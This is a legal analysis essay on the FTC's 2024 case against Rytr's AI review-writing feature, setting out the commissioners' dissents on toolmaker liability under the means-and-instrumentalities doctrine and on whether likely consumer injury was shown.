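# Commissioners Ferguson and Holyoak on the limits of FTC authority over AI

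## What did the FTC accuse Rytr of, and under what law?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is a US agency that protects competition and consumers. In September 2024 it accused Rytr, a company selling an AI writing assistant, of breaking federal law with a feature that wrote customer reviews on request. Rytr settled. Two of the agency's five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted against the case, and each wrote a dissent. In December 2025, by which time Ferguson was chairman, the commission set the settlement aside. The feature was minor, one of dozens in a cheap subscription product, but the dispute is about when the maker of an AI tool is responsible for what customers do with it, and how much evidence of harm the government needs before it acts.

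### The commission and Section 5

The *Federal Trade Commission Act* (1914) provides for five commissioners, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent for seven-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same party. The commissioners decide by simple majority whether to bring a case and whether to accept a settlement. In 2024, Democrats Lina Khan (the chair), Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya held the majority. Ferguson and Holyoak, the two Republicans, had both joined that spring. Ferguson had been solicitor general of Virginia, and Holyoak had held the same post in Utah. They could not block a case that the other three wanted, but they could publish their reasons for opposing it.

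The FTC charged Rytr under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". Unfairness and deception are separate violations with separate tests, and the FTC accused Rytr of both.

The test for deception comes from a policy statement the FTC issued in 1983 and restated in the Federal Register (2016). A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably under the circumstances and is material, meaning that it would probably affect what those consumers do or decide about a product. The FTC does not have to find anyone the statement actually fooled, a point that Ferguson (2024) accepted in his *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*.

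Congress wrote the test for unfairness into the statute in 1994, in what is now section 45(n) of Title 15 of the U.S. Code. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The commission may consider established public policy as evidence, but not as the primary basis for its decision. The test does not require a false statement, so a company can act unfairly without misleading anyone. The FTC can also act before an injury happens, because the test covers practices that are "likely to cause" one.

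Under the same statute, the commission can file a complaint only if it has "reason to believe" that the company has broken or is breaking the law and concludes that a proceeding would be in the public interest. The "reason to believe" standard for making an accusation is much lower than the standard for proving one. If the company contests the case, it gets a hearing, the commission makes written findings, and a federal appeals court can review any resulting order.

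Rytr's case ended in a consent order, a binding FTC order that a company accepts to settle a complaint without a court ruling on the legal theory. A company that signs one faces civil penalties for each violation. The order has weaker direct force against other companies, because only after a contested order does the statute let the FTC seek penalties from other firms that knowingly engage in the same practice.

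### A dog shampoo review from four words

Rytr sold its writing assistant through a website. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the service produced text for 43 "use cases", including emails, blogs, product descriptions, story plots and Google search ads. A free version offered all of them with a cap on output. Subscribers got 100,000 characters for $9 a month or unlimited output for $29 a month. Rytr didn't sell use cases separately, so a customer who wanted unlimited blog posts also got unlimited reviews. Rytr earned $3.8 million between June 2022 and May 2023.

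Rytr added a "Testimonial & Review" option in April 2021. The user picked a language and a tone (such as "formal", "critical", "convincing" or "funny"), typed in keywords or a title, set a level of creativity, and asked for up to three versions. The software returned finished prose but did not post it, so the user had to copy it and paste it elsewhere.

The FTC reproduced four outputs along with what the user had typed. In the clearest of them the user entered "this product" as the name and "dog shampoo" as the review title. Rytr's service wrote back as a delighted dog owner. The dog smelled better than ever, its shedding had gone down and its coat was shinier; the shampoo was easy to use and smelled nice, and everyone should try it. The user had supplied the type of product and nothing else. The dog, the writer's satisfaction, the reduced shedding and the shinier coat all came from the model.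 Less shedding is exactly the sort of claim that might sell a bottle of shampoo, and if the user's dog shed as much as before, or if the user had no dog, the review would be false. (The FTC did not report which tone this user had chosen, so some of the enthusiasm may have been a matter of settings.)

In another sample, a user entered "this roofing company near me" and "called them for roof inspection", and the software wrote a review in the voice of a roofer who had used the company for more than two years. A third user asked about a replica Gucci canvas bag, and the software gave it a capacity of eight litres and a hard shell exterior, which canvas bags don't normally have.

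The complaint also contained figures from Rytr's own records:

| Drafts generated per subscriber | Number of subscribers |
|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | 24 |
| Over 1,000 | 114 |
| Over 100 | 630 |

The top row alone implies more than 240,000 drafts. One subscriber generated over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022, or more than 1,200 a day. Another generated over 83,000 for various packing and moving services. A third generated hundreds for specific garage door repair companies in 13 cities, from Seattle to Port St. Lucie. A fourth, who had signed up with a business email address, generated thousands for a business of the same name.

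These were heavy users, and probably a small minority. Rytr would have had about 11,000 customers if its $3.8 million in revenue had come entirely from subscriptions and every customer had paid $29 a month for the full year. It would have had more if some had paid the lower price. The FTC did not say how many people had used the review feature only a handful of times, or what they had used it for.

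### The two charges

The first count accused Rytr of giving its subscribers the "means and instrumentalities" of deception. Under this doctrine, a party violates Section 5 by giving others the means to deceive consumers. The FTC needed the doctrine because it did not claim that Rytr had misled anyone about its own product, and any deception would have been by its subscribers.

In its second count, the FTC accused Rytr of unfairness and addressed each part of the statutory test. It said the service polluted the marketplace with "a glut of fake reviews," so shoppers would buy goods they would otherwise have passed over and honest businesses would lose sales to dishonest ones. The FTC argued that consumers could not reasonably avoid this injury because the text looked too authentic to tell apart from a real review, and it saw no benefits in a service that produced unlimited false reviews.

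To support both counts, the FTC alleged that the review feature had "no or de minimis reasonable, legitimate use" (de minimis means too small to matter) and that its likely only use was to help subscribers post fake reviews. If that was right, Rytr could not rely on the usual defence that a general-purpose tool has both lawful and unlawful uses.

The FTC did not allege in its complaint that anyone had posted a Rytr-generated review, a point the dissenters stressed. Two lawyers at the firm Kelley Drye, McDowell and Gorecki, wrote in *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness* that they would have expected an allegation that users had posted or used the fake reviews to deceive consumers. The omission does not settle the case, since both legal tests cover conduct that is merely *likely* to mislead or injure. But it does mean the FTC was inferring what subscribers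 had probably done with the drafts from the nature of the tool and the volume of drafts. The agency was a little bolder in its publicity. Ensor (2024), in *Operation AI Comply*, a post on the FTC's business blog, told readers that the conduct had "likely harmed many people".

### What Rytr agreed to

Rytr neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* barred it from advertising, promoting or selling any service "dedicated to" generating consumer reviews or testimonials, or any service marketed for that purpose. The ban had no exception for reviews that a customer would check and correct, or for a feature with tighter limits on volume, but it did not cover the rest of the writing assistant. The order required no payment, imposed reporting and record-keeping duties, and was to run for 20 years. It may have had little immediate effect on the company because, as Holyoak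 (2024) pointed out in the *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Rytr had already stopped offering the feature by the time the FTC announced the case.

The commission approved the complaint and the proposed order by three votes to two on 25 September 2024 and invited public comments until 4 November. It replied to eight commenters, four who supported the case and four who criticized it. On 16 December it finalized the order without changes, again recording a three-to-two vote.

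The Rytr case was one of five that the FTC announced together as Operation AI Comply. In the other four, the FTC accused companies of making deceptive claims to sell their own services, such as a "robot lawyer" or an AI-powered online shop that would supposedly make its buyer rich. Arnold & Porter's *FTC Unveils Expanded Crackdown on AI Abuses* (2024) placed those four squarely within the agency's enforcement tradition. According to the FTC, all five commissioners, including Ferguson and Holyoak, voted for each of them.

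### The majority's case

The FTC's announcement listed statements on Rytr only from the two dissenters, so the majority's reasoning has to come from the complaint, the agency's official analysis in the Federal Register (2024), and its December letters to commenters.

The best argument in these documents is that Rytr's feature made up the details of a review itself, whereas someone typing a fake review into a word processor has to invent them. These details were often ones that a buyer would care about. The FTC alleged that they had "no relation to the user's input", so the review would almost certainly be false for the person who copied and published it. A story plot is supposed to be invented, but readers take a review as a report of the writer's own experience, which the software had no access to.

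The volume of reviews is also suspicious. An honest customer needs one review per purchase. It is hard to think of an honest reason for a single subscriber to want 83,000 reviews of moving services, or for one person to need reviews of garage door companies in Beverly Hills, Grand Rapids and Tucson. People who generate favourable reviews on that scale presumably intend to publish them. The FTC never traced a draft to a website, but the volume is strong circumstantial evidence about those particular subscribers.

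Consumer Reports (2024), the product-testing and advocacy organisation, filed a comment supporting the case, citing evidence that many shoppers always or nearly always check reviews before a new purchase. It argued that Rytr's tool was likely to produce misleading testimonials and that bad actors could easily exploit it in bulk. About five weeks before the case, the FTC had issued a rule against fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, as MediaPost noted in *AI Company Rytr Enabled Users To Create Fake Reviews, FTC Charges*. The rule let the agency pursue businesses that bought fake reviews, while the Rytr case targeted a supplier, which is an attractive option when the buyers are numerous and hard to find.

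The majority also denied that its action was sweeping. Three of the four critical comments, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and two technology trade associations, objected that the FTC was punishing a company merely for offering a service that others could use to deceive. The FTC (2024) replied that the complaint and order were "narrowly focused on the facts of the case", and that neither reflected a conclusion that any company simply offering review generation would violate the act. It pointed to the minimal input, the unlimited output and the subscribers with hundreds or thousands of drafts. It also turned down requests for stricter terms. The Consumer Federation of America and its allies wanted Rytr to restrict output when a prompt was plainly aimed at producing reviews in bulk, but the FTC considered its ban on review services broad enough. The Center for AI and Digital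 Policy wanted impact assessments and records of training data, which the FTC considered beyond the scope of the matter.

These letters moderate the majority's position, but they fit rather poorly with the complaint. If a feature like Rytr's has no legitimate use, a competitor selling the same feature should also be breaking the law, whatever its customers have done so far. If the offence was instead the bulk use by a few hundred subscribers, then what Rytr knew about those subscribers matters, and the FTC had alleged only that the numbers were in the company's records.

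## When is a toolmaker liable for its users' deception?

Ferguson thought a toolmaker's liability depended on what it knew. He accepted the doctrine of means and instrumentalities, which the FTC and the courts had used for a century. He also agreed that it can apply to a product with honest uses, if the seller knows or has reason to know that a customer will use it to break the law. He objected to dropping that condition in the case against Rytr. The FTC had accused the company of selling a tool that could write false reviews, but not of knowing that anyone had posted one.

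### Wool labels and punchboards

The doctrine began with the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Federal Trade Commission v. Winsted Hosiery Company* (1922), a case about underwear labels. Winsted sold knitted garments to shops in cartons marked "Natural Merino", "Gray Wool" or "Australian Wool". None of the garments was all wool, and some contained as little as ten per cent. The company argued that the trade understood these labels, so it had not deceived the shopkeepers who bought from it. Justice Louis Brandeis, writing for the Court, rejected this defence. He wrote that the labels were "literally false", that shoppers believed them, and that a person who furnishes another "with the means of consummating a fraud" is also a wrongdoer. The case concerned unfair competition, in which honest underwear makers lost sales to a dishonest one, but courts and the FTC later applied the principle to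 the deception of consumers.

Ferguson sorted the later cases into two traditional groups. In one, the product itself is unlawful, either because it is inherently deceptive or because its only purpose is to help someone violate Section 5. Mislabeled art is inherently deceptive, and a gallery that sells it passes the deception on to the buyer. A lottery punchboard is a board of small holes, each holding a slip of paper that a shop's customers paid to punch out for a chance to win merchandise. The board deceives nobody, but the FTC regarded its only use as an illegal way to sell goods and pursued the makers for decades.

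The other group is misleading marketing material that a supplier writes and others down the chain repeat. A supplier might give retailers a list of inflated "regular" prices to advertise, or a pyramid scheme's organisers might give recruits false claims about earnings.

Ferguson thought Rytr belonged in neither group. The FTC had not accused it of making any statement of its own, and a customer could use the feature to write an honest review or a false one.

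### Whose violation is it?

Ferguson admitted that the doctrine seems less coherent "the closer one looks". It is hard to classify as either primary liability, for one's own violation, or secondary liability, for helping with someone else's. The FTC has described means and instrumentalities as a form of direct, or primary, liability. That description fits the organiser of a pyramid scheme, whose own false statements reach consumers through other people, better than it fits the punchboard maker, who says nothing false and doesn't run the lottery. Courts in several of those cases spoke of aiding and abetting, and in 2008 the FTC told a Senate committee that the doctrine let it "reach secondary actors".

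Section 5 does not mention aiding and abetting. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle in Shell Oil Company, Inc., C-3912*, Swindle (2000) concluded that the FTC might well have no power to bring aiding-and-abetting cases under Section 5. He pointed to *Central Bank of Denver*, a 1994 securities case in which the Supreme Court refused to read such liability into a statute that did not provide for it. The FTC seems to have had a similar worry in 2022, when it was drafting a rule against impersonation scams. According to a law firm's alert, *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Rule Prohibiting Impersonation Scams*, the agency declined to cover "assisting and facilitating" because the FTC Act does not expressly authorize that kind of indirect liability.

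If some means-and-instrumentalities cases involve secondary liability, part of the doctrine may lack a statutory basis. Swindle avoided this problem by treating the punchboard cases as primary liability, on the theory that the maker reaches consumers through the retailer. Ferguson treated them as aiding and abetting, but did not say whether that meant the courts had decided them wrongly.

### Pencils and video recorders

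Ferguson read the complaint as treating a product as unlawful because someone could use it to write something deceptive. People can also use pencils, paper, printers, word processors and billboards that way, and he did not believe Congress had meant to prohibit those. He also saw a free-speech problem. Courts have limited the government's power to restrict the materials people use to speak, for example by striking down a special tax on paper and ink. He thought the FTC's theory would let it ban Microsoft Word because someone might use it to write a fake review.

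This is a good argument against a somewhat broader theory than the FTC's. The agency alleged that the review feature had almost no legitimate use, not just that someone could misuse it. A pencil has many legitimate uses, so Ferguson still had to address that allegation.

Ferguson found support in copyright law. In *Sony Corp. of America v. Universal City Studios* (1984), film studios sued over the Betamax video recorder, which people could use to copy broadcasts illegally. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony because the recorder was capable of substantial lawful uses, such as recording a programme to watch later. Similarly, under patent law, selling a part that fits a patented machine is not infringement if the part also has other uses. But in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Court allowed a claim against file-sharing companies because they had distributed their software intending to promote piracy.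 Ferguson took from these cases that sellers can be liable because of their state of mind, but not just because their product could be misused.

### What the supplier has to know

Ferguson said the law clearly requires the FTC to show knowledge, or reason to know, when a product has both lawful and unlawful uses, but the authorities he cited are less clear.

Ferguson relied mainly on *Waltham Watch Company v. Federal Trade Commission*, a 1963 decision by the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit. Waltham had licensed its name to David Singer, who imported clocks from Germany and recruited distributors with advertisements about a famous firm more than a century old. That firm had stopped making clocks years before, and Waltham, the successor company that now owned the name, had never made any. Waltham was to receive fifty cents a clock. Its officers knew of many complaints about Singer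 but cancelled the licence only after the FTC had filed its case. Ferguson read the decision to mean that Waltham's knowledge had turned a neutral licence into a means of deception.

The Seventh Circuit held that Waltham could not ignore the complaints, but it did not mention knowledge when it stated the legal rule. Under that rule, people who give others the means to mislead the public are "themselves guilty" of a violation. Knowledge and inaction were enough in that case, but this does not establish that the FTC must always prove them. The case also may not have involved a neutral product. Swindle listed it among the cases on misleading objects because the clocks carried a deceptive trade name on their faces.

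Ferguson also relied on the FTC's settlement with Shell Oil. Shell sold a chemical to makers of fuel additives and told them that in one test it had improved a car's acceleration by 32 feet, or two car lengths. The test car had run for 5,000 miles on treated fuel, whereas drivers typically pour an additive into a single tank. Two of those makers put the 32-foot claim on their packaging anyway. *Public Statement of Chairman Pitofsky, Commissioner Anthony and Commissioner Thompson* (2000) states that the originator of a misleading claim is liable if it passes the claim on "with knowledge or reason to expect that consumers may possibly be deceived". That sentence is about a company's own misleading claims and does not address neutral tools. It also sets a low bar, since most sellers of a review generator would have reason to expect that somebody may *possibly* be deceived.

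The impersonation rule is a closer match. The FTC's 2022 proposal would have prohibited supplying the means and instrumentalities of impersonation, and commenters warned that this could make suppliers liable even if they knew nothing about the scam. The agency left the provision out of the final rule and proposed a new one, limited to suppliers with "knowledge or reason to know" that customers will use their goods or services for unlawful impersonation (Federal Register, 2024). The new standard also had support outside industry, from the digital-rights groups Public Knowledge and Electronic Frontier Foundation (2024), which wanted more specific wording.

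Ferguson said that with this proposal the FTC had acknowledged that Section 5 itself requires the standard. His claim goes too far, since an agency can choose a cautious standard for a new rule without conceding that the statute demands it. Still, the FTC's position is awkward because it proposed the standard in March and left it out of a complaint in September.

Ferguson was also inconsistent about the standard. He began by saying that a supplier is liable if it "knows, or has reason to know" what the customer will do, but ended by saying that the government must, "at the very least", show that the defendant "knew" it was participating in someone else's violation. A manager who reads a report full of suspicious activity and fails to draw the obvious conclusion has reason to know about the wrongdoing but may not actually know about it. The looser standard matches the FTC materials he cited,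 while the stricter one is closer to the general law of aiding and abetting, which he also cited. Under that law, a civil defendant must know that the other person is doing wrong, and a criminal defendant must intend to help.

### Does the lie have to be Rytr's?

Holyoak shared Ferguson's view of the charge. She added that the FTC was trying to impose primary liability on Rytr, and that the "critical element" of primary liability is a misrepresentation by the defendant. Rytr's users chose a review's tone, whether it would be favourable, and whether to revise or post it. The falsehood is also the user's when a review is deceptive simply because the user never tried the product.

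She cited Swindle, who had voted against the Shell settlement for this reason. In his view, Shell had supplied an ingredient and some test results, but Castrol, a large company with its own experts, had written its own advertisements and was responsible for the claims in them.

By itself, this requirement is stricter than Ferguson's. If Rytr learned that a customer was posting fake reviews and kept serving that customer, the reviews would still be the customer's lies. Holding Rytr liable for helping would be secondary liability, which Swindle doubted Section 5 covers. But Holyoak probably did not mean to go that far. She joined Ferguson's dissent, including its knowledge test, and separately considered whether the tool might be inherently unfair or deceptive, citing a punchboard case. She also noted that the FTC had not alleged that Rytr knew how people used the drafts, which would hardly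 matter if only Rytr's own statements counted.

Here is how the two tests apply to four situations:

| Situation | Ferguson's test | Holyoak's requirement of a misrepresentation by the seller |
|---|---|---|
| A lottery punchboard | Liable, because it has no lawful use | Not met, but she seems to accept liability for inherently unfair products |
| Microsoft Word | Not liable | Not met |
| Rytr's review feature, on the facts in the complaint | Not liable, because honest drafting is possible and the FTC alleged no knowledge | Not met, because the review is the user's |
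| Rytr, still serving a named customer after learning that the customer posts fake reviews | Liable | Not met, unless the drafts are Rytr's own statements |

In the last case, Rytr's offence would be continuing to serve one customer, so closing that account might be a sufficient remedy. Read literally, though, Ferguson's test would also make Microsoft liable if it learned that a named subscriber was typing fake reviews in Word, which would be an odd result. He said he was not listing every condition for liability, and he may have wanted another. In the cases he cited on marketing affiliates and company officers, courts required knowledge plus either direct participation in the deception or authority to control it.

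### Was the feature more like Word or a punchboard?

The comparison with Word looks strained given the FTC's order, because a ban on services "dedicated to" generating reviews would not have covered a word processor. But a feature dedicated to reviews is not necessarily dedicated to *fake* reviews. Sony won its case over the Betamax, a machine for recording television, even though a lower court had found that infringement was its most conspicuous or major use.

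So the comparison depends on the FTC's allegation that the feature had "no or de minimis reasonable, legitimate use". Ferguson said he might have agreed to the complaint if this were true. But the FTC had given no facts to support it, and he would have expected the agency to find at least one posted false review if the feature were useful for nothing else. He also thought the feature had an obvious legitimate use. Writing a good review takes time, and a customer can start from a generated draft, remove whatever is wrong and post the rest. Holyoak pointed out that Rytr offered up to three versions at a time, which would make little sense if it expected people to post them without reading them.

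This is a strong reply to the claim that the feature had no legitimate use. It is weaker against the claim that such use was trivial, because neither side had figures on how many people edited their drafts. Ferguson also left out the word "reasonable" when he quoted the allegation, which said "reasonable, legitimate use". The FTC could have argued that starting from an invented experience is not a reasonable way to write an honest review.

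To decide whether a product has enough lawful use, Ferguson asked whether it has any reasonable use apart from violations. In the punchboard case that Holyoak cited, *Peerless Products v. FTC* (1960), the boards were "designed and used primarily" for selling goods by lottery. That phrase may only describe the facts, but a test of primary use would have been much easier for the FTC to meet. The agency could have conceded that some subscribers wrote honest reviews and still won by showing that most of the output went to people writing fake ones.

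The invented details are a harder problem for the dissenters, because a pencil doesn't make up false details for its user. Truth in Advertising (2024), a consumer watchdog that supported the case, emphasized how little the user had to supply. Rytr's subscribers knew the details were invented, but that doesn't help Rytr, since the Supreme Court ruled against Winsted even though most dealers no longer took such labels at face value. Swindle also accepted primary liability for companies that write deceptive telemarketing scripts and sample letters for others to use, and a ready-made review looks a lot like such a script.

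The dissenters could answer that someone who writes a sales script decides what to claim and wants consumers to hear it. Rytr's software produced text on request, about products in which Rytr had no stake, and users could change the text or discard it. Whether a company is the author of made-up details in its model's output is a new question, and the script cases are of limited help because a person chose the false words in them.

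### What did the logs give Rytr reason to know?

The usage records are the best evidence against Rytr under Ferguson's own test. One subscriber apparently used a business email address to generate reviews of that business. A business can't write genuine customer reviews of itself, so anyone at Rytr who looked at that account would have had reason to know the reviews were deceptive. Much the same is true of the subscriber who generated tens of thousands of reviews of moving companies.

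But the FTC did not allege that anyone at Rytr had looked. A company has reason to know something if it has the facts but fails to draw the inference, and it is unclear whether a company "has" facts stored in a database that no one has read. If it does, software companies may have to monitor what their customers write. The National Association of Attorneys General had asked for something similar in the impersonation rule. It urged liability for suppliers who "should have known", which can include facts a company would have found by checking. The FTC's proposal used the narrower "reason to know" wording.

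Even if the logs were enough, they would show that Rytr had reason to know only about the heavy users, while the charge covered its supply of the feature to subscribers in general. A narrower complaint might have met Ferguson's test if it had identified the suspicious accounts, alleged that Rytr's staff had seen the activity, and traced some of the reviews to a website. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, which adopted the "reason to know" version of the test in 2025, described the logs as the closest the complaint came to alleging knowledge.

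### The copyright rule has changed

Since the dissents, the Supreme Court has narrowed the copyright law that Ferguson used as a model, in *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026). Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, had received 163,148 notices of piracy on its network in roughly two years. Music companies sued it for continuing to serve connections that it knew pirates were using, and a jury awarded them $1 billion. A federal appeals court threw out the award but upheld Cox's liability. It applied a test very close to Ferguson's for Section 5, under which a company is liable if it supplies a product "with knowledge that the recipient will use it to infringe".

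The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable, and seven joined an opinion by Justice Clarence Thomas that limits this kind of liability to companies that induce infringement or sell a service tailored to it. Knowing about the infringement is not enough. In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, Ochoa (2026) writes that the opinion appears to reject the older standard of "knowledge plus material contribution".

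The decision supports Ferguson's argument that a product with substantial lawful uses is not unlawful in itself. But copyright law no longer supports his exception for suppliers who know what a customer will do. Under the copyright rule, Rytr would escape liability even for serving a customer it knew was faking reviews, as long as it did not encourage the fakes and its feature had substantial honest uses. The ruling does not interpret Section 5, and the FTC has its own line of cases going back to the wool labels. But Thomas cited *Central Bank* for the principle that Congress ordinarily creates secondary liability expressly, and a company fighting the FTC could use that principle against the knowledge-based liability Ferguson was willing to accept.

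Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, would have kept liability for aiding and abetting in copyright law. In her view, a court can sometimes infer that a supplier intends to help if it is nearly certain that a particular person will do wrong. She thought Cox should win because each notice identified only a connection, which might belong to a household, a hospital or a university, and Cox could not tell who had used it. Rytr would find that argument harder to make about the subscriber with the business email address.

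## Must the FTC show harm before it acts against an AI tool?

The FTC can act before harm occurs, because the unfairness test also covers practices "likely to cause" substantial injury. The agency could in principle have won its second charge against Rytr, for unfairness, without finding a shopper who had read a fake review. The test doesn't mention false statements or knowledge, so the objections to the deception charge don't defeat this one. Ferguson left the unfairness charge to Holyoak and joined her dissent. Holyoak thought the FTC had not shown that injury was likely and had ignored the tool's benefits.

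### No posted review

The complaint did not allege that anyone had posted a draft. Holyoak argued that it treated drafts as finished reviews, as if every subscriber had copied the text onto a website without correcting it. Like Ferguson, she would have expected the FTC to find at least one false review that had reached consumers. She also thought the usage figures were weaker evidence than they seemed, because the FTC didn't say whether the 630 subscribers with more than 100 drafts each had produced them over months or over years.

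In Holyoak's view, unfairness requires proof of harm, not speculation. She cited the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, which Congress later used as the basis for the statutory test. In it, the agency disclaimed any concern with "trivial or merely speculative harms". But a footnote, which Holyoak did not mention, adds that an injury may be substantial if it "does a small harm to a large number of people" or "raises a significant risk of concrete harm". Fake reviews fit the first description well, because someone who buys a disappointing dog shampoo loses only a few dollars, but many people may read the same review. The remaining question is whether the risk was significant.

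### How likely is likely enough?

Two data-security cases are relevant because they also concern companies whose products or systems other people might abuse. In the first, hackers had stolen card details from the hotel company Wyndham. A federal appeals court held that the FTC may bring an unfairness claim "on the basis of likely rather than actual injury", according to Inside Privacy's *Third Circuit Upholds FTC’s Data Security Authority in FTC v. Wyndham*. It also held that a company can be liable for foreseeable harm even if criminals were the more immediate cause. These holdings help the FTC against Rytr, but the agency had also alleged actual harm to Wyndham's customers, so the court didn't have to decide how much evidence of likely harm is enough.

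The second case is closer to Rytr's and had the opposite result. The FTC had sued D-Link, a maker of internet-connected devices, over security flaws that it said hackers could easily exploit. WilmerHale's *District Court Dismisses FTC’s “Unfairness” Claim Against Internet of Things Manufacturer* reports that in 2017 a federal judge in California dismissed the unfairness claim as "a mere possibility of injury at best". The judge noted that the FTC had investigated thoroughly and that the flaws had supposedly existed for years, yet the agency could not point to an incident. The ruling was not final. According to JD Supra (2017), the judge let the FTC amend its complaint and suggested that buying a device less secure than advertised might count as an injury.

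Holyoak did not cite D-Link, but it supports her argument. Rytr had introduced its review feature more than three years before the FTC announced its case against the company, and the agency had at least some of the drafts. Searching review sites for a few distinctive phrases from those drafts would have been an obvious check, and the FTC didn't say whether it had tried.

A security flaw may never be exploited, though, whereas Rytr's heavy users had already taken the first step towards a fake review by generating drafts. The subscriber counts in the FTC's complaint imply at least 380,000 drafts, assuming that the larger groups of heavy users include the smaller ones. If one draft in a hundred reached a website, that would be 3,800 reviews. Some drafts were probably alternative versions of the same text, since a user could ask for three at once. Even so, the subscriber who generated 83,000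 reviews of moving services must have made more than 27,000 requests.

The volume of drafts makes some injury likely, at least from the heaviest users, and that was probably enough to file a complaint. Proving the case at a hearing would have taken more evidence. The FTC could have matched a sample of drafts to published reviews, or questioned a few of the 24 subscribers who had each generated more than 10,000 drafts. It could also have checked the public reviews of the business whose name matched a subscriber's email address. Any of these steps would have largely answered Holyoak without waiting for a consumer to complain.

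### The harm that fake reviews do

In its comment supporting the order, Consumer Reports was disappointed that neither dissent dealt with the harm from fake reviews. But Ferguson and Holyoak had both voted for the commission's rule against fake reviews that August, which passed five to none (Smith, 2024, *The Growing AI Conundrum*).

The evidence from Truth in Advertising, which also supported the order, is mostly surveys in which large majorities of shoppers say they read reviews. Several come from companies that sell review software, and reading reviews isn't the same as losing money on fake ones. Consumer Reports went further, reporting that Amazon claimed to have detected more than 250 million fake reviews in 2023. It also cited a study linking favourable Yelp reviews to restaurant revenue 5 to 9 per cent higher, which gives businesses a reason to cheat, and estimates that 30 or 39 per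 cent of online reviews are false. These estimates are shakier. The headline of the article behind the 39 per cent figure describes the reviews as "unreliable", which is not quite the same as false.

The most useful evidence is an experiment by Which?, a British consumer group. Shoppers were significantly more likely to choose a product that Which? had advised people to avoid when fake reviews and similar tricks made it look better. This is evidence that fake reviews lead people to buy worse products.

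None of this research is about Rytr. It shows that shoppers would probably be harmed if subscribers posted their drafts, which Holyoak did not really dispute. Consumer Reports argued that subscribers would, relying on the design of the feature, which invented anecdotes from a few words of input. It added, correctly, that the FTC did not need to find a posted review, but the words it quoted in support come from a clause of the U.S. Code about foreign commerce rather than from the unfairness test.

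### Can a wrong draft be useful?

Even a practice likely to cause substantial injury is not unfair if its benefits to consumers or competition outweigh that injury. The FTC saw no benefit in "a service that generates an unlimited number of false reviews", but it assumed that the reviews would be false. A review need not be false if the user corrects the draft before posting it.

Holyoak found that the tool had several benefits. It saved time, and it might lead people to write reviews they otherwise wouldn't have bothered to write, which would help other shoppers and the honest businesses that earned the praise. She also thought subscribers benefited from unlimited use of more than 40 writing tools for one price, since they didn't have to watch a character count.

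Holyoak's most interesting argument is that a draft review can be useful because it is wrong. She took the FTC's example, in which Rytr's software claimed that a shampoo had reduced a dog's shedding. The dog's owner might never have thought to mention shedding, but on reading the draft might remember that the dog had been shedding *more* and correct the review. Other shoppers would then learn about the drawback.

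A user could certainly edit a draft into an honest review, but Holyoak had no evidence of how often this happened. Consumer Reports thought it "incredibly unlikely". An honest user would have to delete most of the invented details and add real ones, so the draft would save little work. The group also found an archived page from 2022 on which Rytr promised that users could "quickly write candid testimonials and reviews for people and services". The page listed four steps, none of which was editing. Consumer Reports overstated its case when it wrote that users could not add their own details. The form accepted keywords and phrases, so a dog owner could have typed "smells nice but sheds more".

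Truth in Advertising argued that consumers have no economic reason to pay for help with honest reviews, and that Rytr's marketing seemed to target companies, marketers and entrepreneurs. This is a good reason to doubt that ordinary shoppers bought subscriptions for the review feature. Some people may still have used it honestly, because Rytr had a free version and subscribers who paid for blog posts got reviews at no extra cost. The benefits Holyoak describes come mainly from people who write an occasional review of something they bought, while the FTC mainly suspects people who generated thousands of reviews. Holyoak and the FTC could each be right about the group they focus on, which is a reason to ask whether the order had to treat the two groups alike.

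### A ban on the whole feature

Holyoak thought the order went too far even if Rytr had broken the law. She wrote that the FTC had alleged that users might misuse the service, and that banning a useful product for that reason is inconsistent with the unfairness test. The 1980 policy statement partly supports her, because in it the FTC said that it weighs the costs of a remedy, including "reduced incentives to innovation". Innovation is therefore part of the legal test, not just her policy preference.

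The supporters' comments also help the case for a narrower order, though perhaps the supporters didn't intend this. Consumer Reports faulted Rytr for not limiting how many reviews one user could generate for the same product and for not monitoring abuse. It compared Rytr with Qchex, an online service that let customers create cheques on any bank account number without adequate checks that they controlled the account. The FTC sued Qchex for unfairness and won, even though cheques have honest uses. That precedent helps the FTC because it shows that a company can act unfairly by failing to prevent foreseeable fraud. But Qchex's failure was a lack of safeguards, and an order modelled on that case could have required Rytr to cap the number of drafts, ask for the customer's own experience and investigate suspicious accounts. The order the FTC chose barred Rytr from selling a review tool even with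 all of those protections.

The ban may also achieve little. When Consumer Reports asked ChatGPT for ten fake five-star reviews of a Ukrainian restaurant in Washington, it wrote them. The group thought the legal analysis should differ for a general-purpose chatbot, which has far more benefits and is much harder to protect against every misuse. But it saw a "strong case" that ChatGPT's developers should take at least some measures against fake reviews.

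SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, raised roughly this concern. It objected that a customer could write a fictitious review just as easily with Rytr's "Email" option, and that it could not tell what separated the banned feature from the others. The balancing test does distinguish them, since an email tool has many more honest uses than a tool made for reviews. But the test is applied one product at a time, which gives developers little certainty in advance.

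### Settlements that companies treat as law

Holyoak's complaint about settlements also concerns certainty. Other companies read the FTC's settlements and may change what they do for fear of being next, even though no court has tested the legal theory behind them. She warned the commission against using settlements to advance claims that a court would probably reject. She quoted William Kovacic, a former commissioner, who wrote in 2008 that the prospect of settling can relax the standards an agency applies to its own case.

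Rytr had already dropped the feature, and the FTC's consent order required no payment, so signing was presumably much cheaper than going to court. Rytr's consent is therefore weak evidence of whether the FTC would have won.

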